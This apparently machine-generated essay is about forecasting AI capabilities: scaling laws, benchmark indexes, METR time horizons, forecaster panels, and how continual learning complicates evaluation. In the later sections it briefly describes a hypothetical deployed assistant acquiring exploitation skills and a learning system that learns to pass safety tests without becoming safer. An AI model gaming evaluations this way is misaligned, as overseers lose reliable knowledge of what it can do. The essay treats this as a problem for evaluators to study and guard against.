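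Partial credit does not remove every jump. Berti and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which sudden improvements on two exams remained under smoother measures. They also describe experiments from 2026 in which researchers trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed. Near the critical size, most runs either learned the task or failed, but the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. On this account, a forecaster could predict the probability of success but not the result of a single run. Even when partial credit produces a smooth curve, a five-digit sum is correct only if every digit is right. The curve therefore helps only a forecaster who was tracking the right measure before the jump and knew how to convert it into correct answers.

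### A few factors behind many benchmarks

Another approach predicts some benchmark scores from others, without using the loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the results of 77 models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. One factor, which they interpret as general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding two more, which they interpret as reasoning and programming, raised the total to about 97%.

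Within a family of models trained in the same way, these factors rise in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, though families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability. A forecaster can therefore combine models from many companies to see a curve in more detail than a single family would allow, since one family might supply only three to five points.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger ones would perform. The formulas worked well on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. They also predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent from those of much weaker models. Ruan and colleagues published the formulas in May 2024. When they checked them that September against 20 new models, including one with 405 billion weights, the predictions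 held up.

This is good evidence that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly can be predicted. But the forecasts looked about four months ahead and covered benchmarks that already existed. The method also needs some models that score at least slightly above chance, so it offers little help with a task that every current model fails completely, or with an ability that nobody has thought to test.

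Epoch AI's capabilities index reduces everything to one number. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The function σ again gives a share between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch rescales the results for its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

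Under this formula, steady overall progress can produce a sudden rise on one benchmark. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. If a benchmark has a slope of 2, a year's progress raises the score of a model that starts 2 units below the benchmark's difficulty from 1.8% to 5.2%, and the score of a model that starts level with the difficulty from 50% to 75%.

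Ho and colleagues tested how well the capability trend up to September 2024 would have predicted the following year. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived around then. They chose that date because it was the hardest for the method, so the small error is encouraging for forecasts of overall progress.

Changes in the trend are harder to handle. Looking back, Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024. When they tested their detection method on simulated data that contained a doubling, it usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations without acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so a forecaster who revised the trend at every alarm would often be reacting to noise.

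A single number also leaves out specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark that tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Hardly any models score well on new benchmarks at first, so the data provide little information about how difficult those benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty, which would make forecasts based on that estimate too low.

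### Forecasts in hours of human work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses ability as a length of task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. (This has nothing to do with the forecast horizon, the time between a forecast and the date it is about.)

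To estimate it, METR first has people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the model would complete 24-minute tasks 80% of the time. So the same model could have a time horizon of two hours or 24 minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be.

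Forecasters who use this measure usually assume that the horizon will keep doubling at a constant rate, so their forecasts depend heavily on the rate they choose. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. A one-hour horizon would grow in two years to 11 hours at the slower rate and 100 hours at the faster one. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget and can no longer expand so quickly.

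The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while models were improving within the easier range could overstate how fast their horizons will grow beyond 30 minutes.

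METR has also been running out of suitable tasks. In May 2026 it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. In the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Difficulty measuring capabilities is different from difficulty predicting them, but it makes forecasts harder to check.

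### Two forecasts from a straight line

Ho and colleagues' formula suggests a simple way to forecast a benchmark. If capability rises steadily, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer should rise along a straight line:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The calculation below applies this to two benchmarks, using only scores available before the results. Nobody published these forecasts at the time. ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests whether a model can discover rules from its own actions. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, does not test this kind of learning over a series of attempts.

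| | ARC-AGI-3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | 0.5% (March 25, 2026) | 5% (July 2025) |
| Later score | 7.8% (July 9, 2026) | 48% (May 2026) |
| Forecast for September 2026 | 27% | 74% |
| Result | 62.7% | 97.6% |

On ARC-AGI-3, the log-odds rose from −5.29 to −2.47 in 106 days. Another 56 days at the same rate would bring them to −0.98, or 27%, on September 3. On FrontierMath, the log-odds rose from −2.94 to −0.08 in ten months, and another four months at the same rate would bring them to 1.07, or 74%.

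Both forecasts were far too low, though much better than a guess of no change. The ARC-AGI-3 forecast missed by 36 percentage points and the FrontierMath forecast by 24, but the FrontierMath forecast was further off in time. The ARC-AGI-3 line would have reached 62.7% in late October, eight weeks after the actual result, while the FrontierMath line would have taken another nine months to reach 97.6%. Surprises like the one on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore not limited to tests of learning.

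A line through two points is very fragile, though. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 on July 24, only 15 days after GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The forecast for September 3 depends almost entirely on which scores the forecaster uses:

| Scores used | Forecast for September 3 |
|---|---|
| March 25 and July 9 | 27% |
| March 25 and July 24 | 66% |
| July 9 and July 24 | 97% |

The middle forecast would have been nearly right, and someone who made it in late July would have concluded that the benchmark was quite predictable. Scores close to zero are also a problem, because small differences between them greatly change the log-odds. If the first ARC-AGI-3 score had been 1% instead of 0.5%, the original forecast would have been 21%.

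The tests also changed. ARC Prize revised its prompt in May, and the September score on FrontierMath comes from a corrected set of 43 problems rather than the original 50 used for the first score. Removing faulty problems can raise a score even if the models have not improved. If no model had solved any of the seven removed problems, the earlier scores would have been about 6% and 56% on the smaller set, and the forecast would have been 81%. With only 43 problems, one more failure would have reduced FrontierMath's nine months to seven.

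A more basic weakness is that these two benchmarks were picked after the fact, and they are famous partly because scores on them rose so fast. A fair test would include benchmarks on which progress stalled. Two cases chosen this way cannot show how often straight-line extrapolations fail, let alone whether they fail more often than they used to.

In July, Alberto made a similar forecast in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writing that if the line on the chart continued, ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year. The calculation with the March and July scores gives a similar result, a score of 90% on December 31. With the harness that preserves a model's reasoning, GPT-6 Astra reached 98.6% nearly four months before that date, so the forecast looks too slow. With the standard harness, the model was still well short of saturation, so the forecast is still undecided.

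A forecast can also get the date of a capability wrong even if capabilities grow smoothly with the inputs to AI development. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety plans partly on the assumption, called approximate continuity, that general capabilities will not make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. The assumption sets no limit on progress per month, because AI might speed up research and make the inputs grow faster. It concerns general capabilities, so a leap on one benchmark would not contradict it.

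### What panels of forecasters predicted

Panels of forecasters can consider factors that a trend line ignores, such as a new training method or a chip shortage. Organizers usually ask many people for a probability or a date and report the median. The forecasters may disagree about what will stay the same, and the median does not show their reasons.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a large forecasting tournament in 2022. The participants included specialists in AI and other fields, as well as superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. By the summer of 2025, several of the AI questions could be scored. The table shows the average probability each group had given to progress being at least as fast as it turned out to be.

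| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, superforecasters more than experts. On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores come to 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

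The four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because they all involve mathematics or question answering by language models and all benefited from the same burst of progress. They also come from a single tournament, so they cannot show whether accuracy changed over time. In 2026, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

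Most long-range forecasts can't be checked yet, so we can only track how they change. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the median date for the first "general" AI system was about fifty years away in 2020. By the end of 2024, the median was 2031. By July 2026, after a year and a half of rapid progress, it had moved later, to October 2032, so the expected wait was almost the same as at the end of 2024.

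Moving a forecast by several decades in four years suggests that any narrow range in 2020 would have been dishonest. It does not prove that the earlier forecast was wrong, because good forecasters should change their minds, in either direction, when they learn something.

Forecasts also depend on how general AI is defined. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, four years before their date for the more demanding version. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 that summer, assuming that general AI arrives before 2100. Their definition requires a system to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The 2028 and 2050 dates are for very different achievements, so the 22-year gap between them doesn't measure how much forecasters disagree.

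### A forecast about AI research itself

Forecasts also have to allow for AI speeding up the work of AI companies. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on an investigation of Anthropic that METR published in November, based on internal data and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

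Taken at face value, a doubling of the overall pace with 80% of the increase due to AI means that AI alone produced a speed-up of about 1.8 times, so Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low. But METR's range for the overall pace runs from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range.

METR also cautions that its calculation uses tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

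Forecasters who used only public information would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. Zvi grants that one could argue the pace among publicly released models had stayed the same, apart from a single step up at Claude Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the public trend correctly and still been wrong about what Anthropic could already do.

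Other forecasts overestimated progress, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Real research work was much messier than benchmark tasks, and AI could complete only much shorter pieces of it. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. It also grew more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress.

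The findings of METR and Naam can both be true. Models may improve faster than expected on tasks with a clear score and slower than expected on work where someone first has to decide what the task is. But the two findings draw on data from different companies, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic could help settle the question by releasing the same measurements of real work that OpenAI did.

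## The argument that learning makes long-run forecasts harder

Past forecasts cannot settle whether learning makes AI harder to predict. Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics as well as on tests of learning, and they overestimated it on some real research work. There is still a case for expecting learning to cause trouble over long periods, though its parts are scattered across papers and essays that people wrote for other purposes. Put together, it has four premises:

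1. Forecasts extrapolate from tasks and systems that people have already tested.
2. A system with a general learning procedure can gain abilities that it lacked when people tested it.
3. Which abilities it gains depends on experience, feedback and memory that forecasters cannot see in advance.
4. Errors about the rate of learning grow with the forecast horizon, and learned methods that people keep also change later systems.

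If all this is right, long-run forecasts become less accurate as AI systems come to depend more on learning.

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished task-based systems, which people optimise separately for each task, from generalisation-based systems, which handle new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on their experience with others. He saw the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. His example was the job of a chief executive, which depends on so much context, and has so few people to learn from, that nobody could collect enough data to train a system on it directly. He expected a system to become good at the job by training on quite different tasks with plentiful data. A forecaster can follow task-based progress by watching which tasks companies collect data for, but this reveals much less about what a generalising system will be able to do.

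*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes continuous learning from new data among the ways a model could gain abilities after release. Ou and Burnham argued in July 2026 that if a system can learn on the job, it is harder to determine before release whether it has dangerous abilities, because it could acquire them later. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues give the fullest account in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, where they argue that predictions about a system that keeps learning may fail beyond a certain horizon. Their argument is about how one released system will change, and they do not extend it to the state of AI in ten years.

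### Forecasts start from tested systems

Few people dispute that forecasts extrapolate from tests. Scaling laws, capability indexes and time horizons all start from existing models' scores on existing tasks, and panels of forecasters look at the same scores. Anderljung and colleagues add that a general-purpose model could have so many abilities that testing for all of them is nearly impossible. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) note that a particular ability can appear suddenly even though the training loss falls smoothly throughout, and they compare this to water freezing at a certain temperature.

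However, extrapolating from tested tasks may work well for forecasting overall progress. Ruan and colleagues found that a single general factor accounts for most of the differences between models on standard benchmarks. If the ability to learn is closely tied to that factor, extrapolating the factor already takes better learning into account.

A simple model shows how learning could make particular forecasts worse and leave overall ones almost untouched. Let the error in forecasting a task's score have a shared part, with a typical size of σ_g, and a part specific to that task, with a typical size of σ_s. If the specific parts are independent, the typical errors are

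$$\text{one task: } \sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2} \qquad\qquad \text{average of } n \text{ tasks: } \sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2/n}$$

The numbers in the table are invented, in percentage points.

| Shared error | Specific error | Typical error, one task | Typical error, average of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 12.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 10.0 | 6.1 |

In the middle row, learning has made it less certain which tasks a system will be good at. This makes the forecast for a single task much worse but hardly changes the forecast for the average across tasks. In the last row, the uncertainty is about how good systems will be at learning in general. Better or worse learning moves performance on every task in the same direction, so averaging over more tasks does not reduce this uncertainty.

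Learning could also make forecasts for particular tasks easier, because a system that could quickly make up for any weakness would have fewer odd gaps in its abilities. Current systems are far from able to do this. In the tests by Asawa and colleagues, the same model improved greatly with experience in one series of problems and hardly at all in another.

### Abilities gained after release

People have discovered some abilities only after a model's release, and Anderljung and colleagues list several ways this had happened by 2023. Users found that a model solved problems better when they asked it to reason step by step. Others gave models calculators and search engines, had one model search for prompts that worked better, or trained a model further on specialised data. These examples show that a test at release can miss a great deal, but they are mostly things that people did to a model or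 with it, so they do not show that the model learned anything from use.

Cases of the second kind are still mostly hypothetical, at least where the ability is dangerous. An article in Lawfare suggests that training during use could let a model carry out a cyberattack that was previously beyond it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then works for users for six months. Some of these users are security researchers who discuss software vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons. The assistant learns from these conversations and, without anyone intending it, becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities, so the original test report no longer describes it accurately.

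Whether this can happen now depends on what counts as learning. The Oxford article counts only changes to the weights, which excludes remembered chats and retrieved documents. It says that such continual learning had not reached frontier models at scale and was probably still some way off. Pacchiardi and colleagues count three kinds: learning that lasts for one session, learning saved in an external store, and learning that changes the system's own parameters. By their broader definition, the premise is already true of some models, which can use notes from practice games to play Epoch's board game better. The broader definition makes more sense for forecasting, because an ability that a system loads from a file has the same effects in the world as one stored in its weights, as long as the file is available.

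Most of this apparent learning may be recognition. Much of what looked like learning from examples in the early experiments turned out to be the model selecting a task it already knew. If that were true in general, the training data would limit what a system could become, and developers could find those limits before release by trying enough prompts. Ou and Burnham similarly took their July results as evidence that AI systems were "fairly limited by their training distributions". They thought it plausible that focused training would improve the models at such games, and that companies had not made it a priority.

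Their later results weaken this conclusion, since newer models did improve with practice. And a limit that depends on the training data is only useful to a forecaster who knows what the data contain. Ou and Burnham point out that this has become harder to know as companies spend billions of dollars on data. Even a forecaster with a complete inventory of the data wouldn't know how a system might combine familiar steps.

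### A limit set by human text

Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, makes a stronger version of the claim that training sets a limit. He distinguishes the question of which abilities a model of a given size will develop from the question of which abilities such models could ever develop. He thinks the first may have no reliable answer, but the second probably does. A language model acquires its skills because they help it predict what people write. For example, keeping track of what a character in a story knows helps it predict what that character will say next. People wrote the text using human abilities, so human abilities should be enough to understand it, and training does not push a model to develop abilities unknown to humans.

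Trial and error has no such limit. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself and keeping whatever helped it win, and it found strategies that no human player had known. Nolfi wrote that language models receive a fixed sequence of words, cannot influence what they see next, and do not learn by trying things out.

Nolfi's limit concerns the kinds of ability a model can have, and he does not think it rules out superhuman performance. A model could combine the knowledge of many people and use far more text at once than anyone can remember. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained one network to imitate expert players of many Atari games, each of whom had learned a single game. The network outperformed some of them.

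The argument was reasonable for models trained only on text, but it describes current systems much less well. Companies now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works. Agents run tests, submit their work and choose their next step based on the results, so they influence what they see next. Through trial and error in both training and use, systems can find methods that nobody wrote down. Human text still shapes what they try first. The research agents that Chen and colleagues studied could experiment freely, but they mostly produced variations on published methods.

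Even if the limit held, it would be little help in forecasting what a system will be able to do by a given date. People can prove theorems, run companies and break into computer networks. A forecaster who knew that a future system would have only abilities that people have still wouldn't know which of them it would have in 2030.

### Experience that nobody can see in advance

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system by its state z, which covers everything it carries over from earlier use, such as the current conversation, saved notes and any changed weights. After turn t of session s, its answer to a question x is a random draw from

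$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

A test at release describes all later use of a frozen system, because z is the same for every user and on every day. If the system learns, the test covers only its state at release. Two copies that start out identical diverge as they encounter different users, tasks and tool outputs. Their own behaviour adds to the divergence, because a user's next question depends on the system's last answer, and an agent that chooses a tool learns only what that tool can show it.

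Some of this experience is impossible to obtain beforehand. *EdgeBench* gives private records and internal tools as examples of knowledge that never appears in training data. Evaluators could write artificial memories as long as real ones, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the contents would be hard to imitate. Over several months, each lesson leads to a decision, and the result teaches the next lesson. Building an equivalent history before release would probably take too long.

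Full knowledge of a system's future experience might still not be enough. Skills can spread to unexpected places: Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a finding that adding computer code to a model's training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language. They also raise the possibility that learning systems are chaotic, as the weather is. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference δ₀ grows exponentially, and predictions stop being useful at a time T, when the difference reaches some size Δ that matters:

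$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If differences doubled every week and a forecast became useless once they had grown a hundredfold, the forecast would be useful for 6.6 weeks. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely would extend that by only 3.3 weeks.

A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns. An assistant that reads its old notes, acts on them and writes similar new ones could reinforce a habit indefinitely, while another copy reinforces a different habit. If every test led to the first habit, testers would learn nothing about the second. One pair of runs that start almost identically and end far apart is enough to show that a system is sensitive to small initial differences, but no number of runs that stay close together can rule out that sensitivity.

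Pacchiardi and colleagues say only that this is plausible. Their reasons come from the mathematics of other systems, and they say that how common or severe these problems are in practice is an empirical question. Relatedly, Nolfi thinks predicting text suits machines partly because small differences do not compound as they do for a robot moving through the world. An agent whose actions affect the situations it faces later is more like the robot.

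Average learning curves are regular, which counts against a strong version of this worry. On *EdgeBench*, the average score was predictable over several hours, although progress on single tasks was not. Averages can be predictable even in a chaotic system. For example, next July in Lisbon will probably be dry, even though nobody can say now whether it will rain on a given day. Similarly, if a million copies of an AI system diverge, their average ability may still follow a smooth curve.

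Averages are the wrong measure for some questions, though, especially about danger. Suppose each of a million copies independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking up some harmful skill within a year. About ten copies will then acquire it, and the chance that none does is below 0.01%. But an evaluator who gave 1,000 copies a year of realistic experience and tested them all would have a 99% chance of finding nothing. It would be correct to forecast both that a typical copy will not have the skill and that some copy will. If the copies shared their notes, they would no longer be independent, and one discovery could reach all of them.

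### Errors that grow with the horizon

Suppose that performance grows as experience raised to some power b. Economists use curves of this type, usually for the way production costs fall as an industry makes more of a product, and Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, offer a method for turning them into forecasts with a range of outcomes. If a forecaster's value of b is off by 0.1, the forecast will be off by a factor of

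$$\frac{E^{\,b+0.1}}{E^{\,b}} = E^{\,0.1}$$

where E is the number of times over that experience has grown. The table compares a forecast that uses b = 0.3 with a true value of 0.4.

| Growth in experience | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 1.26 |
| 100 times | 4.0 times | 6.3 times | 1.58 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 times | 15.8 times | 2.00 |

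A forecasting error that is tolerable after tenfold growth in experience becomes a factor of 2 after thousandfold growth. How soon this happens depends on how quickly experience grows. If experience grew tenfold every year, the forecast would be off by a factor of 2 after three years. If it grew by 10% a year, as it might for someone ten years into a career, the error after three years would be only 3%. AI systems could be at the fast end of this range, because developers can run many copies at once and let them learn from one another.

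None of this is peculiar to learning, however. Any uncertain growth rate behaves in the same way, whether it concerns AI, solar panels or a savings account. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a trend disturbed by random shocks and derives how forecast errors grow with the horizon. In the simplest case, the expected squared error is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

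Here τ is the forecast horizon in years, m is the number of years of past data, and K is the typical size of a year's shock. The term τ comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The term τ²/m comes from estimating the trend from limited data, and it is the larger of the two when τ is greater than m. With ten years of data, the sum in brackets is 1.1 for a forecast one year ahead, 20 for ten years and 120 for thirty years, and 90 of that 120 comes from error in the estimated trend.

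I think this objection succeeds against the premise as it stands. Growing errors explain why long-run forecasts are harder than short-run ones, but not why learning would make long-run forecasts harder than they would be without it.

Learning would matter in its own right only if it made yearly progress more erratic, which raises K, or made old data less relevant, which lowers m. Kept methods could lower m. If someone found a much better training algorithm and every later system used it, data from before the discovery would be little help in predicting progress after it. Suppose a forecaster has ten years of data but only the last two still apply. For a forecast five years ahead, the sum in brackets rises from 7.5 to 17.5, which makes the typical error about 50% larger. Other breaks in the trend, such as a new chip or a sudden change in spending, have the same effect.

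The premise also requires that performance can keep growing. On a single task with a maximum score, errors about the rate of learning eventually have little effect on the forecast. For example, if the S-shaped curve from *EdgeBench* has a ceiling of 100 points and a midpoint of one hour, the predictions for β = 0.5 and β = 0.6 differ by 3.9 points after 10 hours, 3.2 after 100 hours and 1.5 after 1,000 hours. By then the main uncertainty is where the ceiling lies. The growing errors in the table above therefore apply to open-ended abilities, where a system that has mastered one task can go on to a harder one.

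### Investment, computing power and the harness

Other causes may produce larger errors than learning does. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024, and the data used to train language models grew about threefold a year. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies computing power by 1,024 and fivefold growth by 3,125. A forecaster who chose the wrong end of that range would be off by a factor of about three on computing power alone. Forecasts can also change what they predict. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms whose estimates of house prices influence the prices. A trend line could have a similar effect if it led a company to buy more chips.

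Their main example of a surprising ability also owes little to learning after release. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems in FrontierMath to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models. Kolt and colleagues connect this to the greater computing power that reasoning models use while working on a problem. Someone who defines learning broadly could say that o3 learned from its failed attempts as it reasoned, but it did not build on months of experience.

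The effects of learning and the harness are harder to separate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with a different harness, largely because that harness let the model keep and check what it had learned. The same harness would have done little for a model that could not learn. Since the effect of each depends on the other, there is no single correct way to divide the forecast error between them.

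Continual learning might add little to the error of a three-year forecast but a lot to that of a fifteen-year one. The survey in *Perspectives on continual learning* is consistent with this, though its seven respondents are too few to establish anything. Five of the seven gave less than a 50% chance that agents which learn continually would be widespread within three years, but four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI systems to transform society would be of this kind. Forecasters also have to predict how continual learning itself will develop. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* lists as open questions which milestones will come first, and when.

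### What forecasters can change

Most capability forecasts concern a level of skill, such as a benchmark score by a certain date. Forecasters could also predict the rate of learning, using the gain that Asawa and colleagues measure, which separates improvement from starting skill. The forecast "By 2028, AI will be able to process insurance claims" is nearly impossible to score. A better version would give one probability that the best available system will handle 60% of a new insurer's claims correctly on its first day, and another that it will handle 85% correctly after 500 claims. If only the first came true, the forecaster would know that the mistake was about learning.

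Forecasters should also state what experience and harness they assume, including how many attempts the system gets, who corrects it and how soon, whether its notes last between sessions, and whether copies share them. They can then estimate separately how likely anyone is to provide those conditions. If there is a 50% chance that some insurer will do so by the target date, and an 80% chance that the system succeeds if one does, the overall probability is 40%, assuming that it would fail otherwise. Two forecasters who both arrive at 40% may disagree about each part, and those disagreements are easier to investigate than a single number.

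For the same reason, it helps to separate forecasts about averages from forecasts about particular abilities, and to say whether a forecast concerns a typical copy of a system or the most capable one. A narrow range may be justified for the average but not for the other forecasts.

### Testing again after use

A more direct remedy is for evaluators to retest a system once it has gained experience. Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers repeat their risk assessments when they learn something important about a released model. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, warns that many existing evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, unchanging model, so repeating the old tests may not be enough.

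*ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for research agents in 23 disciplines, has a procedure that others could copy:

1. Let the agent learn from a set of tasks and the feedback on them.
2. Freeze the agent and clear anything temporary, so that only lasting changes remain.
3. Test it on new problems from the same datasets, to measure its gain.
4. Test it on problems in the same discipline from other datasets, to see whether the gain carries over.
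5. Test it again on earlier tasks and compare the results with those from just after it learned them, to see what it has forgotten.

These steps cover most of what *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) requires to show that a system has learned. The improvement has to survive delay and interference from other tasks, transfer beyond the remembered cases, and remain open to revision when the world changes, so a new entry in memory or a higher score on one task is not enough. Openness to revision needs a separate test, such as changing a rule the system has already learned.

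Freezing a copy also avoids a problem that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes. A system that keeps learning during its tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. *EdgeBench* deals with this by scoring snapshots of an agent's work at fixed intervals and hiding those scores from the agent.

Evaluators would still have to decide when to test again. The Oxford article proposes that evaluators state how long their reports remain valid, and that regulators limit how far a system may drift from its tested state before someone has to re-evaluate it. It may be better to schedule tests by the system's experience than by the calendar. If performance grows as experience to the power of 0.3, every tenfold increase in experience roughly doubles performance, so tests after 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of use would be about one doubling apart. But an ability that appears suddenly just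 after a test could still go unnoticed until the next one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also want evaluators to forecast how a system will change. They propose putting many copies of the system through long simulated histories before release, some typical and some hostile, and pausing the learning at intervals to measure each copy's capabilities and tendencies. Evaluators would use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a system will change, with a stated uncertainty, from its current state and likely next experiences. They cite an early version by Bigelow and colleagues, who used a Bayesian model to predict a language model's behaviour as evidence accumulated in its context. Such a monitor could fail if small differences grow quickly, or if real users expose a system to situations that the simulations didn't cover.

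Developers could reduce that risk by building systems that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that make small differences shrink over time, limits on how much experience a system may accumulate between checks, and switches that pause or reverse the system's learning when the monitor can no longer track it. Each of these could reduce the benefit a company gets from a system that learns, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that companies would be free to ignore them.
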